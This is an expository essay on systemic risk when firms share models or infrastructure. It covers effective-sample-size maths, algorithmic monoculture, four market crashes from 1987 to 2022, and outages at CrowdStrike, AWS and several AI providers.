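Firms that share a model may also act alike even when nothing fails. Suppose each of N firms decides how much of a stock to buy or sell. Each decision has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the decisions always match.

The variance of the total has two parts. The N firms contribute Nσ² on their own account, and the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contribute ρσ² each. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average decision:

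[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more firms join. The second doesn't, because it represents the movement they have in common.

If the decisions were fully independent, an average of n of them would have variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for n gives the effective number of independent decision-makers:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

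| Number of firms | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The average outcome of a thousand firms with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 varies about as much as the average of two independent firms. Adding another thousand firms barely reduces that variation, because the effective number of independent firms cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

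Survey statisticians have long used this correction for samples of people who resemble each other, such as members of the same household. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives it for teams of AI agents, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to a panel of nine AI models and finds that they provide two effective votes. The formula is exact when every pair has the same correlation. Otherwise it is an approximation, and an average correlation can hide a cluster of firms that always move together.

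The effective number also describes only variability. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) warns against using it to predict how well a majority decides. Suppose 1,001 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. Half the time they all copy one answer, and the other half they answer independently. The correlation is 0.5, so the effective number is about two. The majority is almost certain to be right when they answer independently and is right 70% of the time when they copy, so overall it is right about 85% of the time. Two independent people who tossed a coin to settle disagreements would be right 70% of the time.

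For the same reason, a moderate correlation between firms could mean that they always behave somewhat alike, or that they usually behave independently and occasionally behave identically. The second pattern would worry a supervisor more if the days when firms behaved identically tended to be bad ones.

### A better algorithm that makes everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing has gone wrong and the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. The harms described so far arise only when the shared component is wrong or down.

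Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with its own evaluators or with a common algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest person on its ranking who is still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the applicant the algorithm ranked second, whereas if both use their own evaluators, the second firm chooses from a separate ranking.

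In an example based on one of the paper's ranking models, three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluators rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Competitor uses its own evaluators | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own evaluators** | 1.241 | 1.229 |
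| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both adopt it and end up with 1.236 each, when they could have had 1.241 by keeping their own evaluators. When the algorithm wrongly ranks the best applicant last, neither firm hires her. With separate evaluations, the second firm might have corrected the first firm's mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can lengthen every driver's journey.

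Their theorem needs two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either ranking is better on average than the second person on it. The second is that the firm choosing second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

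The conditions don't always hold. With 15 applicants and one common pattern of errors, the second firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. In another standard model, sharing makes no difference. For sharing to do harm, the algorithm must also be only slightly better than the evaluators, because a large enough gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of a second opinion.

The losses are usually small. One example in the paper has a loss of about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Small losses can still persist for a long time because no breakdown draws attention to them.

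### The case for sharing an algorithm

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of shared algorithms, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It examines the usual objections, mainly in hiring, and finds most of them weaker than they look.

The most prominent objection to a shared hiring algorithm is that anyone it rejects will be rejected by every firm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this overlooks competition for applicants. If 90 firms have one job each and there are 100 applicants, ten people will be left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. When firms share a ranking, the runner-up for one job gets the next. With 90 separate rankings, an applicant can come second on all of them and remain jobless if each firm prefers somebody different. The shared algorithm and the separate ones may exclude different people, but without further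 assumptions neither arrangement is more likely to exclude a whole social group.

They also think a shared algorithm could either increase or reduce gaming by applicants. It might encourage gaming because everyone has the same target, but when firms use different algorithms, an applicant can pick one firm and game that firm's test.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously. Many separate judgments contain more information than one, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. Hedden and Raghavan reply that real judgments are never fully independent, and that a firm can profit by finding good people whom the common algorithm has missed. They also cite a result that firms choosing freely achieve at least half of the best possible total value. That guarantee is weak, but they say the loss is much smaller outside contrived cases.

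Hedden and Raghavan's main remedy is an ensemble, a single shared algorithm that combines the scores of many algorithms. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, an ensemble picked the best people because every hiring decision used all the available information. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They concede that an ensemble may be impractical to build, because someone still has to do the work of all the separate evaluators.

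Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning perhaps the most compelling. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two products, always taking the one with the better record so far. If the better product has an unlucky start, everyone drops it and nobody discovers the mistake. Separate groups that keep separate records give it several chances. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely than a single group to produce the information needed to identify the better product. They add that real platforms often avoid this problem by deliberately showing users some less proven options.

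The reply about exclusion may not fully extend to finance. It works because the number of jobs is fixed, so firms can't all hire the same person or all hire nobody. Funds face no such limit on selling, and twenty of them can place the same sell order on the same morning. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that lending resembles hiring, because lenders have a certain amount of money they want to lend. But if a shared model overstates the risk of a recession, lenders may reduce that amount together, and more borrowers would then go without loans.

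An ensemble can reduce errors, but if one company runs it for everyone, it is another shared component that can stop working. Neither paper models an outage or a sudden shock.

### Telling the two mechanisms apart

When many firms get into trouble at once, four tests help to distinguish price-driven herding from the failure of a shared component.

| Test | Herding with price feedback | Failure of a shared component |
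|---|---|---|
| Must firms observe each other or a price? | Yes | No |
| Does the damage grow through feedback? | Yes | No |
| Does new damage end when the service returns? | Not necessarily | Usually |
| Does adding suppliers help? | Only if firms then act differently | Yes, if the suppliers don't share the faulty part |

In the first test, each firm has access to its AI service but no news of competitors or prices. Duke would still have lost ChatGPT. Banerjee's diners, unable to see each other's choices, would have followed their own tips, and nearly all would have gone to the better restaurant. Twenty funds with the same model fall between these cases. They could all place the same first order, but they could not react to the price drop those orders caused.

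The second test depends on whether one firm's response made things worse for another. A growing number of affected firms doesn't prove such feedback, because a common cause can also affect firms gradually. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some common causes, such as heat or vibration, wear down several devices over time. A faulty software update could likewise reach a provider's customers in batches.

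Silent faults complicate the third test because they can cause losses that continue after the repair without any feedback. If a model has misread income figures for a month, correcting it stops the bad decisions, but lenders still hold the bad loans made that month. In a loss spiral, by contrast, new forced sales can follow even after the original fault is gone.

Adding suppliers can fail to stop either mechanism. If every customer of a failed provider switches to the same backup at once, the extra requests could overload it, and the outage would then reinforce itself through capacity instead of prices. In the loss spiral, indebted funds could each use a different AI provider and still have to sell, because their loan agreements require it.

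## What happened in four market crashes

People who investigate a crash rarely have the evidence those tests require. They can see prices, and sometimes who sold, but they can't rerun the day without the trading rule or fund they suspect. Official inquiries and economists have still reconstructed four episodes in some detail: the crash of October 1987, the quantitative funds' losses of August 2007, the Flash Crash of May 2010 and the crisis in UK government bonds in September 2022.

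### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, had 60 days to investigate the crash and obtained records of individual trades from the main exchanges. It put much of the blame on portfolio insurance, the selling rule in Gennotte and Leland's model.

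Institutions had between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, an amount that had more than quadrupled that year. A typical program called for selling over 20% of the portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. Most insurers sold index futures in Chicago, contracts whose value follows a whole basket of shares, because that was quicker and cheaper than selling the shares themselves. Before the crash, the insurance had also helped push prices up, because pension funds put more money into shares when they expected to be able to get out quickly.

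The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, when the US government reported a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than investors expected, and interest rates rose. The same morning, members of Congress announced a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and the shares of takeover candidates collapsed. By Friday's close, the Dow had lost more than 250 points. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client that had followed its adviser's instructions exactly learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

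That Monday, insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, which was over 40% of futures trading excluding the exchange's own market makers. Three of them also sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly. When the insurers' futures sales in Chicago made futures cheaper than the matching shares in New York, arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, bought the futures and sold the shares, which spread the selling to New York.

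A few mutual fund groups also sold, because they had made it easy for customers to withdraw money and now had to raise cash for them. One mutual fund group accounted for about a quarter of share trading in the first half hour. Some hedge funds, investment banks and pension funds understood the insurers' rule and could see that the insurers were behind schedule, so they sold in the hope of buying back at lower prices.

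In October 1987, the traders who had worked out what was coming sold first. This complicates Gennotte and Leland's conclusion that mechanical sales do less harm when sellers announce them in advance. Their model assumes that buyers learn the size of the sales and know that no bad news caused them, so the traders' behaviour doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that a selling rule known to only some traders may do more harm than a secret one. Most investors knew much less than these traders. McGraw Hill's *Two mysterious crashes* argues that the insurers' clients might have bought less insurance if they had known how many others had bought it.

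Some of the damage came from overloaded equipment that traders shared. The New York Stock Exchange's automated order system, DOT, received orders for 396 million shares on Monday, and at times the printers on the trading floor couldn't keep up. After about 2 p.m., some arbitrageurs stopped using DOT because they couldn't rely on their share orders going through in time. At first this held back their sales of shares, which helped the Dow recover briefly. But the arbitrageurs had also been buying futures. Without them, futures fell far below the value of the underlying shares, people who might have bought shares took the gap as a warning, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes of trading.

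Before the market opened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, promised to supply the financial system with cash. The Dow rose almost 200 points in the first hour but lost that gain by 12:30. Futures trading stopped at 12:15, and shares rallied until it resumed. A lasting recovery began only in the afternoon, as large companies announced plans to buy back their own shares. The Dow closed up 102 points.

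Falls in other countries give reason to doubt that portfolio insurance caused the crash. *The International Crash of October 1987* (Roll, 1988) compared 23 national stock markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20% that month. In local currency, the US fall was the fifth smallest. Several Asian markets had begun to plunge on 19 October before New York opened. Countries with computer-directed trading tended to have milder falls. The best predictor of a country's fall was how strongly its market had followed the world market in earlier years. Portfolio insurance was largely an American product, yet in dollars the UK market fell 22.1% and the US market 21.6%, according to Roll's figures as given by McGraw Hill.

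The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, also disputed the cascade theory, the idea that insurers and arbitrageurs had driven prices down in a spiral. In its final report, the CFTC (1988) argued that such a process could explain at most a brief and limited realignment of futures and share prices, and that this realignment resulted from the fall in share values.

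Roll's comparison is strong evidence that portfolio insurance didn't cause the worldwide fall, but weaker evidence about the worst two days in New York, because a figure for the whole month doesn't show how far prices overshot within it. The Dow closed at 1,738 on Monday and settled between 1,900 and 2,000 in the following days, so roughly a third to a half of Monday's loss was temporary. Forced selling and the jammed order system could plausibly account for that part, although the Federal Reserve's promise and the buybacks must have contributed to the recovery. The lasting part of the loss looks more like the worldwide fall that Roll describes.

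### Similar portfolios in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in history reported record losses, even though the S&P 500, a broad index of US shares, rose slightly. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30% of its value.

These were mostly "market-neutral" quantitative funds. They used computers to pick shares that looked cheap or promising, bought them, and sold short (borrowed and sold) an equal value of shares that looked poor. A general rise or fall in the market would cancel out, and the fund would earn the difference between the two groups' returns. Because that difference was normally small and steady, funds commonly borrowed enough to hold positions worth four to ten times their own money.

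*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) proposes an "unwind hypothesis", in which one or more large funds had to close their positions quickly to raise cash or reduce debt, possibly because of losses in an unrelated market such as mortgages. Selling the shares they owned pushed those prices down, and buying back the shares they had shorted pushed those prices up. Any fund with a similar portfolio lost money on both sides and cut its own positions, which caused further losses at other funds. This is the same loss spiral that affects indebted funds, except that it also works through short positions.

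The portfolios were probably similar because their managers drew on the same ideas. Academic journals had for years published articles on the returns from shares that were cheap relative to a company's book value or earnings, and from shares that had recently done well. A fund manager could read those articles, build a model from scratch, and still own much the same shares as a competitor.

Khandani and Lo found that portfolios of cheap shares lost ground throughout July, which they take as a sign that somebody was already selling steadily. They identify a burst of selling from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on Wednesday 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m. Portfolios based on momentum, meaning recent gains in price or earnings, held up until Wednesday 8 August, then fell sharply too.

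They suspect that the losses spread that Wednesday because some high-frequency hedge funds stopped trading. These funds had been acting as informal market makers, buying whatever had just dropped and selling whatever had just risen. Unlike the exchange's official specialists, the funds had no duty to keep trading. They had lost money on Monday and Tuesday and, by this account, could tell that much more selling was coming.

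The losses reversed on Friday 10 August without any official purchase of shares. By Monday's close, portfolios based on each of the five measures Khandani and Lo studied were within 2% of their value on the morning of the 8th. Khandani and Lo suggest that new money had arrived to pick up bargains and that the original sellers had finished. Many funds still couldn't recover what they had lost. For example, a fund with $10 million of its own money and $80 million of positions would lose $2.4 million, almost a quarter of its capital, if the positions fell 3%. If its lender or its own loss limit then forced it to halve its positions, a complete recovery in prices would return only $1.2 million.

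Khandani and Lo acknowledge that most of this account is inference, because no hedge fund gave them its trading records. They built five artificial portfolios, each from a ranking of the 1,500 companies in a broad US index, and tracked them at five-minute intervals using public trade records. They also checked whether shares at the top and bottom of the rankings were being traded unusually often, as they should be if funds were closing positions at both ends. In early August, the rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between shares. From January through June, the figure had stayed below 5%. This fits their hypothesis well, but it doesn't show who sold first or why.

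Part of the dispute is about whether anyone could have seen it coming. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", a remark Khandani and Lo quoted in an earlier paper with the same main title. If returns followed the usual bell curve, nobody would expect even one such move in the lifetime of the universe, so the risk models were wrong. Goldman's asset managers said afterwards that there had been no obvious warning signs. But Khandani and Lo estimate that by 26 July a $5,000 trade moved a share's price as much as a trade of about $353,000 had on 2 July. Somebody watching trading costs might have noticed a problem without being able to identify it.

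In the earlier paper, they wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened. By 2008, they doubted that even those directly involved fully understood it. Each fund knew its own positions and loan terms, but not how many other funds held the same shares.

As far as anyone knows, the quantitative funds of 2007 had built their own models and made their own choices, but their portfolios still overlapped. This weakens Calvello's argument that separate design choices protect AI managers from a monoculture.

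### One large order on 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash began with a single seller, which makes it an awkward example of herding. The standard account comes from a joint report by the CFTC and the SEC, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on an already volatile day, a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are electronically traded futures on the S&P 500. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the group was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

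The rule treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more selling, which is usually reasonable but failed here. High-frequency traders, who buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold a large position, bought some of the contracts and soon began to pass them among themselves. According to the regulators' report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. All these trades counted towards the volume on which the algorithm based its sales, although hardly any took contracts off the market.

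By 2:45, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28, the exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started. The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points and recovered within about half an hour.

Individual shares also crashed, and they kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a share drops to a set price. The fall triggered these orders when few buyers remained. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

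Kirilenko and colleagues had much better data than Khandani and Lo, because the CFTC gave them records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, including the accounts on both sides. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded and identified 16 as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days. Slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed an order for 75,000.

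Researchers disagree about whether the high-frequency traders made the fall worse. Kirilenko and colleagues measured how these traders' holdings moved with prices from second to second, and found that the relationship did not change significantly while prices were falling. This is good evidence against the claim that the high-frequency traders panicked or fled. The slower market makers did change their behaviour.

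The fast traders may still have made the crash worse, however, by trading as they did on ordinary days. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34% of all aggressive sales, those in which the seller accepts a price that a buyer has already posted, but about 55% of those made just before the price ticked down. They were regularly among the first to sell as a price fell, and they traded the same way on 6 May. Shortly before the pause, they also sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively while prices dropped further. A strategy that does little harm in a market with many buyers can do more harm when few are left.

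The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied that its large order had caused the fall, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The selling continued until 2:51, so more than half of the order went through after the pause, while prices were recovering. If the order alone had been enough to cause the fall, the continued selling should have kept prices down.

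The order did, however, produce the largest one-day net change in any trader's E-mini position up to then that year. While prices were falling, investors reducing their positions for the day sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought, nearly the same as the 35,000 the algorithm sold in that time. Without the order, buying and selling by these investors might have nearly balanced. The order was most likely dangerous only in combination with a shortage of buyers, which eased after the pause.

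CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, argued that the E-mini market had stayed deeper and more orderly than the market for shares. CME had a stake in that conclusion, but the extreme trades did occur in shares and share-based funds. Among the other researchers Kirilenko and colleagues cite, some found abnormal order flow in the hours before the crash, and others suspect that arbitrage between the E-mini and a large S&P 500 fund broke down. The E-mini records can't settle these questions because they leave out orders that traders withdrew and don't show what the same firms were doing in shares.

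### Pension funds and gilts in September 2022

Many British pension schemes hold long-dated gilts (UK government bonds) because they owe their members payments for decades. When interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to cover those payments, but its gilts also gain value. Schemes that couldn't afford enough gilts turned to liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed against the gilts they had to buy more.

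Suppose an LDI fund has £30 million from pension schemes, borrows £70 million and buys £100 million of long-dated gilts. If the yield (interest rate) on those gilts rises by one percentage point, their price might drop by 20%. The gilts are then worth £80 million, and the fund's capital falls to £10 million. Its gilts are now worth eight times its capital, up from just over three times. To return to the original ratio, the fund must get £14 million from the pension schemes or sell about £47 million of gilts.

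On Friday 23 September 2022, the UK government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from less than 4% to about 5% by the following Wednesday. Lenders asked liability-driven investment (LDI) funds for more collateral. Pension schemes with their own LDI accounts could often send cash quickly, but smaller schemes shared pooled funds, and their trustees could need days to approve and transfer a payment. Pooled funds made up only 10% to 15% of the LDI sector, but they had to sell gilts at once. Many of the usual buyers were LDI investors with the same problem, and each round of sales raised yields again.

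Fund managers told the Bank of England that several LDI funds were about to owe more than they owned, according to a 5 October letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee from Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank. On 28 September, the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day, and the 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point the same day. The Bank stopped on 14 October, having bought £19.3 billion of the £65 billion it had originally been ready to buy.

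The pension schemes were short of cash but weren't going broke. Higher interest rates had reduced the cost of the pensions they had promised, and many schemes were better funded on paper at the end of the week than at the beginning. Their funds had to sell to meet their loan terms that day.

British politicians still argue over whether the budget or the pension funds caused the crisis. Yields jumped as soon as the government announced the tax cuts, before forced sales could have had much effect, so the news clearly contributed. But on the day the Bank intervened, yields fell steeply even though the tax cuts were still government policy, which is hard to explain unless forced selling had pushed yields too high. Bank staff later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to LDI selling. They could match regulatory records of gilt trades with records of borrowing, which nobody could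 do for the funds of August 2007. Their figure is still an estimate, because it depends on how prices would have moved without the forced sales.

### How much investors herd in ordinary times

The most widely used measure of herding comes from *The Impact of Institutional Trading on Stock Prices* (1992), by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. For each share in each quarter, they counted the funds that had increased their holding (B) and those that had reduced it (S), and calculated

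H = |B / (B + S) − p| − AF

where p is the proportion of buyers across all shares that quarter. AF is an adjustment for chance, the average gap one would expect if the funds had decided independently.

Suppose ten funds trade a share in a quarter when half of all trades are purchases, so p is 0.5. If eight of the ten buy, the proportion of buyers is 0.8, which is 0.3 above p. If each fund had decided by coin toss, the average gap above or below p would be about 0.12. Subtracting that from 0.3 gives an H of about 0.18.

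Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny applied this to 769 US pension funds from 1985 to 1989. The average H was 0.027. If buyers and sellers were evenly balanced overall, about 52.7% of the funds trading a typical share would be on the same side. The average H was about 0.06 for the smallest companies. Later studies of US mutual funds found averages of around 0.03.

These numbers are small. If funds' decisions on every share tilt 2.7 percentage points toward buying or selling, the correlation between any two funds' decisions is about 0.003, so a large crowd of such funds could still be equivalent to more than 300 independent decision-makers.

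The measure would miss much of what happened in the four episodes. It compares each share with the average for all shares, so if 90% of funds sell every share in the market, p drops to 0.1 and H is about zero. It counts a small fund the same as the portfolio insurer that sold $1.7 billion of shares and futures on 19 October 1987. Quarterly figures would also combine the selling of 6 August 2007 with anything the funds bought back by the end of September. A low H is evidence that fund managers don't usually crowd into or out of particular shares, but it doesn't rule out institutions all selling at once under pressure and causing a crash.

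As Bikhchandani and Sharma warn of trading data generally, the measure also can't separate copying from a shared response to news.

### Copying, common rules and common holdings

| Episode | Common rule | Common holding | Reaction to other traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Portfolio insurance | US shares | Some traders sold ahead of the insurers |
| August 2007 | Limits on debt and losses | Similar long and short positions | Some market makers probably withdrew |
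| May 2010 | Stop-loss orders, in shares only | Not central | Fast traders followed short-term price moves |
| September 2022 | Collateral terms on loans | Long-dated gilts | Little sign of it |

An information cascade isn't the best explanation for any of the four. There is good evidence that some traders in 1987 sold because they expected portfolio insurers to sell, but they were trying to profit from those predictable sales and did not think the insurers were well informed. Investors may have copied one another without leaving a trace in the records, particularly the frightened investors of October 1987. Institutions may also have imitated each other earlier, when deciding whether to adopt portfolio insurance or a popular quantitative strategy. None of these investigations was designed to test that.

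A shared rule mattered most in 1987 and a shared holding in 2007 and 2022, but the two causes overlap more than the table shows. The funds of 2007 probably held similar shares because they used similar methods. In both 2007 and 2022, loan terms and loss limits, which are also rules, turned the shared holdings into forced sales. The Flash Crash fits neither category well. One seller followed a badly chosen rule in a market with too few buyers, and many traders acted alike only through their stop-loss orders.

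This shifts attention away from whether firms' AI systems copy each other. The funds of 2007 caused one another serious losses without sharing a supplier and, as far as the evidence shows, without copying. A regulator would have learned little about the danger from a complete list of their software vendors, but a great deal from a list of their positions and debts.

People study these four crashes because prices collapsed, so the cases can't show how often a shared trading rule leads to a crash. Portfolio insurance was already widespread during the calm months of 1987, and LDI funds had borrowed against gilts for years before 2022. Calculating how often crashes follow would require a count of the weeks when thousands of investors followed the same rule and the market absorbed their trades, but nobody commissions official reports on those weeks.

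Four cases also can't separate the causes from each other. Debt, similar positions, mechanical selling and a shortage of buyers appeared in different combinations, and most of the crashes involved at least three of them. The fund managers Khandani and Lo studied might have survived the same overlap in their positions if they had carried less debt. The pooled LDI funds might have survived with the same debt if their trustees could have sent money within a day. Separating the causes would take evidence in which only one condition changes.

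## What happened when shared software and AI services failed

The cause of a software failure is easier to confirm than the cause of a market crash, because engineers can usually find the faulty file or setting, remove it and see whether the trouble stops. Companies often publish the result as a post-mortem, a written account of the fault and the repair. Post-mortems tend to be precise about causes and times, but they include little about customers' losses, which the company may not know and has little desire to publicize.

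### One file and millions of crashed computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon is security software that runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of an attack. The company sent out a routine file of new detection rules at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The rules could draw on 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity, but Falcon supplied only 20. The mismatch had done no harm for months because no rule had needed the last item. When one of the new rules did, Falcon tried to read the missing item and Windows crashed.

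CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists several missed chances to catch the mistake. The program that checked new files was also written to expect 21 items, so it approved this file. All the company's tests had used a setting that accepted anything in the 21st place. CrowdStrike didn't try the file on a small group of customers first.

The CrowdStrike update disabled millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024), about 8.5 million by Microsoft's estimate. The outage took television stations off the air, disrupted air travel and led hospitals to cancel appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals 'root cause' of global Microsoft meltdown*.

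CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't received it yet. But machines that crashed every time they started often couldn't download the correction, and somebody had to repair them by hand. The number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike didn't return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July, ten days after the update.

This was a common-cause failure with almost no feedback, since one crashed computer didn't crash the next. The outage lasted because the damage was on customers' own machines, and a single fix at the supplier couldn't restore them all. Customers of an AI provider are better off in this respect, because they have nothing to reinstall when the provider's computers recover.

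### Amazon's outage outlasted its cause

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, storage and databases, and many firms use its data centres in Northern Virginia. DynamoDB, one of the databases there, also supports many of AWS's own systems. DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific Time on 19 October 2025.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entry in DNS, the internet's address directory. AWS ran three independent copies of this software for safety, but the fault came from a conflict between two of them. One copy had fallen far behind and was still applying an old list of addresses when another applied a newer list and began deleting outdated lists. The slow copy replaced the new list with its old one, and the other copy then deleted that old list while it was in use. This left DynamoDB with no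 address, and the software couldn't repair the entry by itself.

Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., and customers could reach the database again by 2:40. But the disruption as a whole lasted until 2:20 p.m., so about four fifths of it came after the repair. Three further problems prolonged it:

1. AWS can start a customer's new virtual machine only on a physical server that its management system has checked in the last few minutes. Those checks depended on DynamoDB and had lapsed. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no set procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming requests and restart parts of the system, which emptied the queues. All the servers were available again by 5:28.
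2. A backlog of network settings had built up in the meantime. New machines started but couldn't connect to anything promptly, and the delays lasted until 10:36 a.m.
3. An automatic health check tested some of these machines before their settings arrived, and wrongly concluded that working equipment had failed. The failover system responded by taking capacity out of service, and some applications had too little left for their traffic. The connection errors ended after engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m.

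The last of these problems resembles the risk limits that make banks sell when prices become volatile. Removing one machine that fails its check is sensible, but when many machines fail the same misleading check, removing them all puts more load on the rest.

The outage affected some customers more than others. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, so firms that needed new ones that day had the worst problems. Firms that kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in another region could use those. But customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, lost one way of logging in worldwide for about an hour and a half, because it depended on a system in Virginia.

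AWS's support centre also had a backup and switched to another region as planned. One component then returned wrong information about customers' accounts, so the centre locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the centre to ignore this component if it failed to respond, but hadn't prepared for it to return wrong information.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the outage took down the messaging app Signal, caused problems for Slack and Zoom, and affected thousands of websites and apps. Nobody has published a reliable count of the firms affected or their losses.

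### An OpenAI outage that came in two waves

On 23 July 2026, a supplier of OpenAI's computing infrastructure was doing routine network maintenance. Its maintenance system extended the work to the wrong devices and removed the routes that carried traffic into and out of one region. OpenAI says the first errors occurred at 7:44 a.m. Pacific Time. Its engineers began moving traffic to other regions at about 8:49, and the service had begun to recover by 11:16.

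The supplier's automatic defences, which block floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a service, then caused a second wave of errors by discarding OpenAI's traffic in more regions. OpenAI had to get the supplier to lift them, and everything was working again by about 2:26 p.m. Nearly half of the outage came after the first recovery. OpenAI didn't say what triggered the defences, but a large amount of diverted or returning traffic can look like an attack, so the recovery itself may have triggered them.

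BTW Media counted 12 affected components of OpenAI's API, two of ChatGPT and four of Codex. At that point OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many customers the fault affected or what share of requests failed. Its later account refers only to "some users" and doesn't name the supplier. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, is a plausible candidate because it has a post-incident report for its West US region on the same date, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

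### Three AI services on one morning

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down at once on 3 September 2026. Outages of single AI services are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called a simultaneous outage of all three unusual. The times below come from the companies' status pages and statements, converted to Pacific Time.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended |
|---|---|---|
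| Claude, one model only | 5:37 a.m. | 5:56 a.m. |
| Claude, several models | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. |

Published timelines differ slightly. For example, ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives 9:15 as the time OpenAI closed its incident, while Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of the status entry, gives 9:55. OpenAI fixed its routing error at 8:17 but later recorded another period of errors.

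The first reports found no common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* said none of the companies had identified one. AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro its services were operating normally. Some coverage blamed an Azure region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck found no such failure in Microsoft's official history. A day later, Xinhua still had no confirmation of a shared cause.

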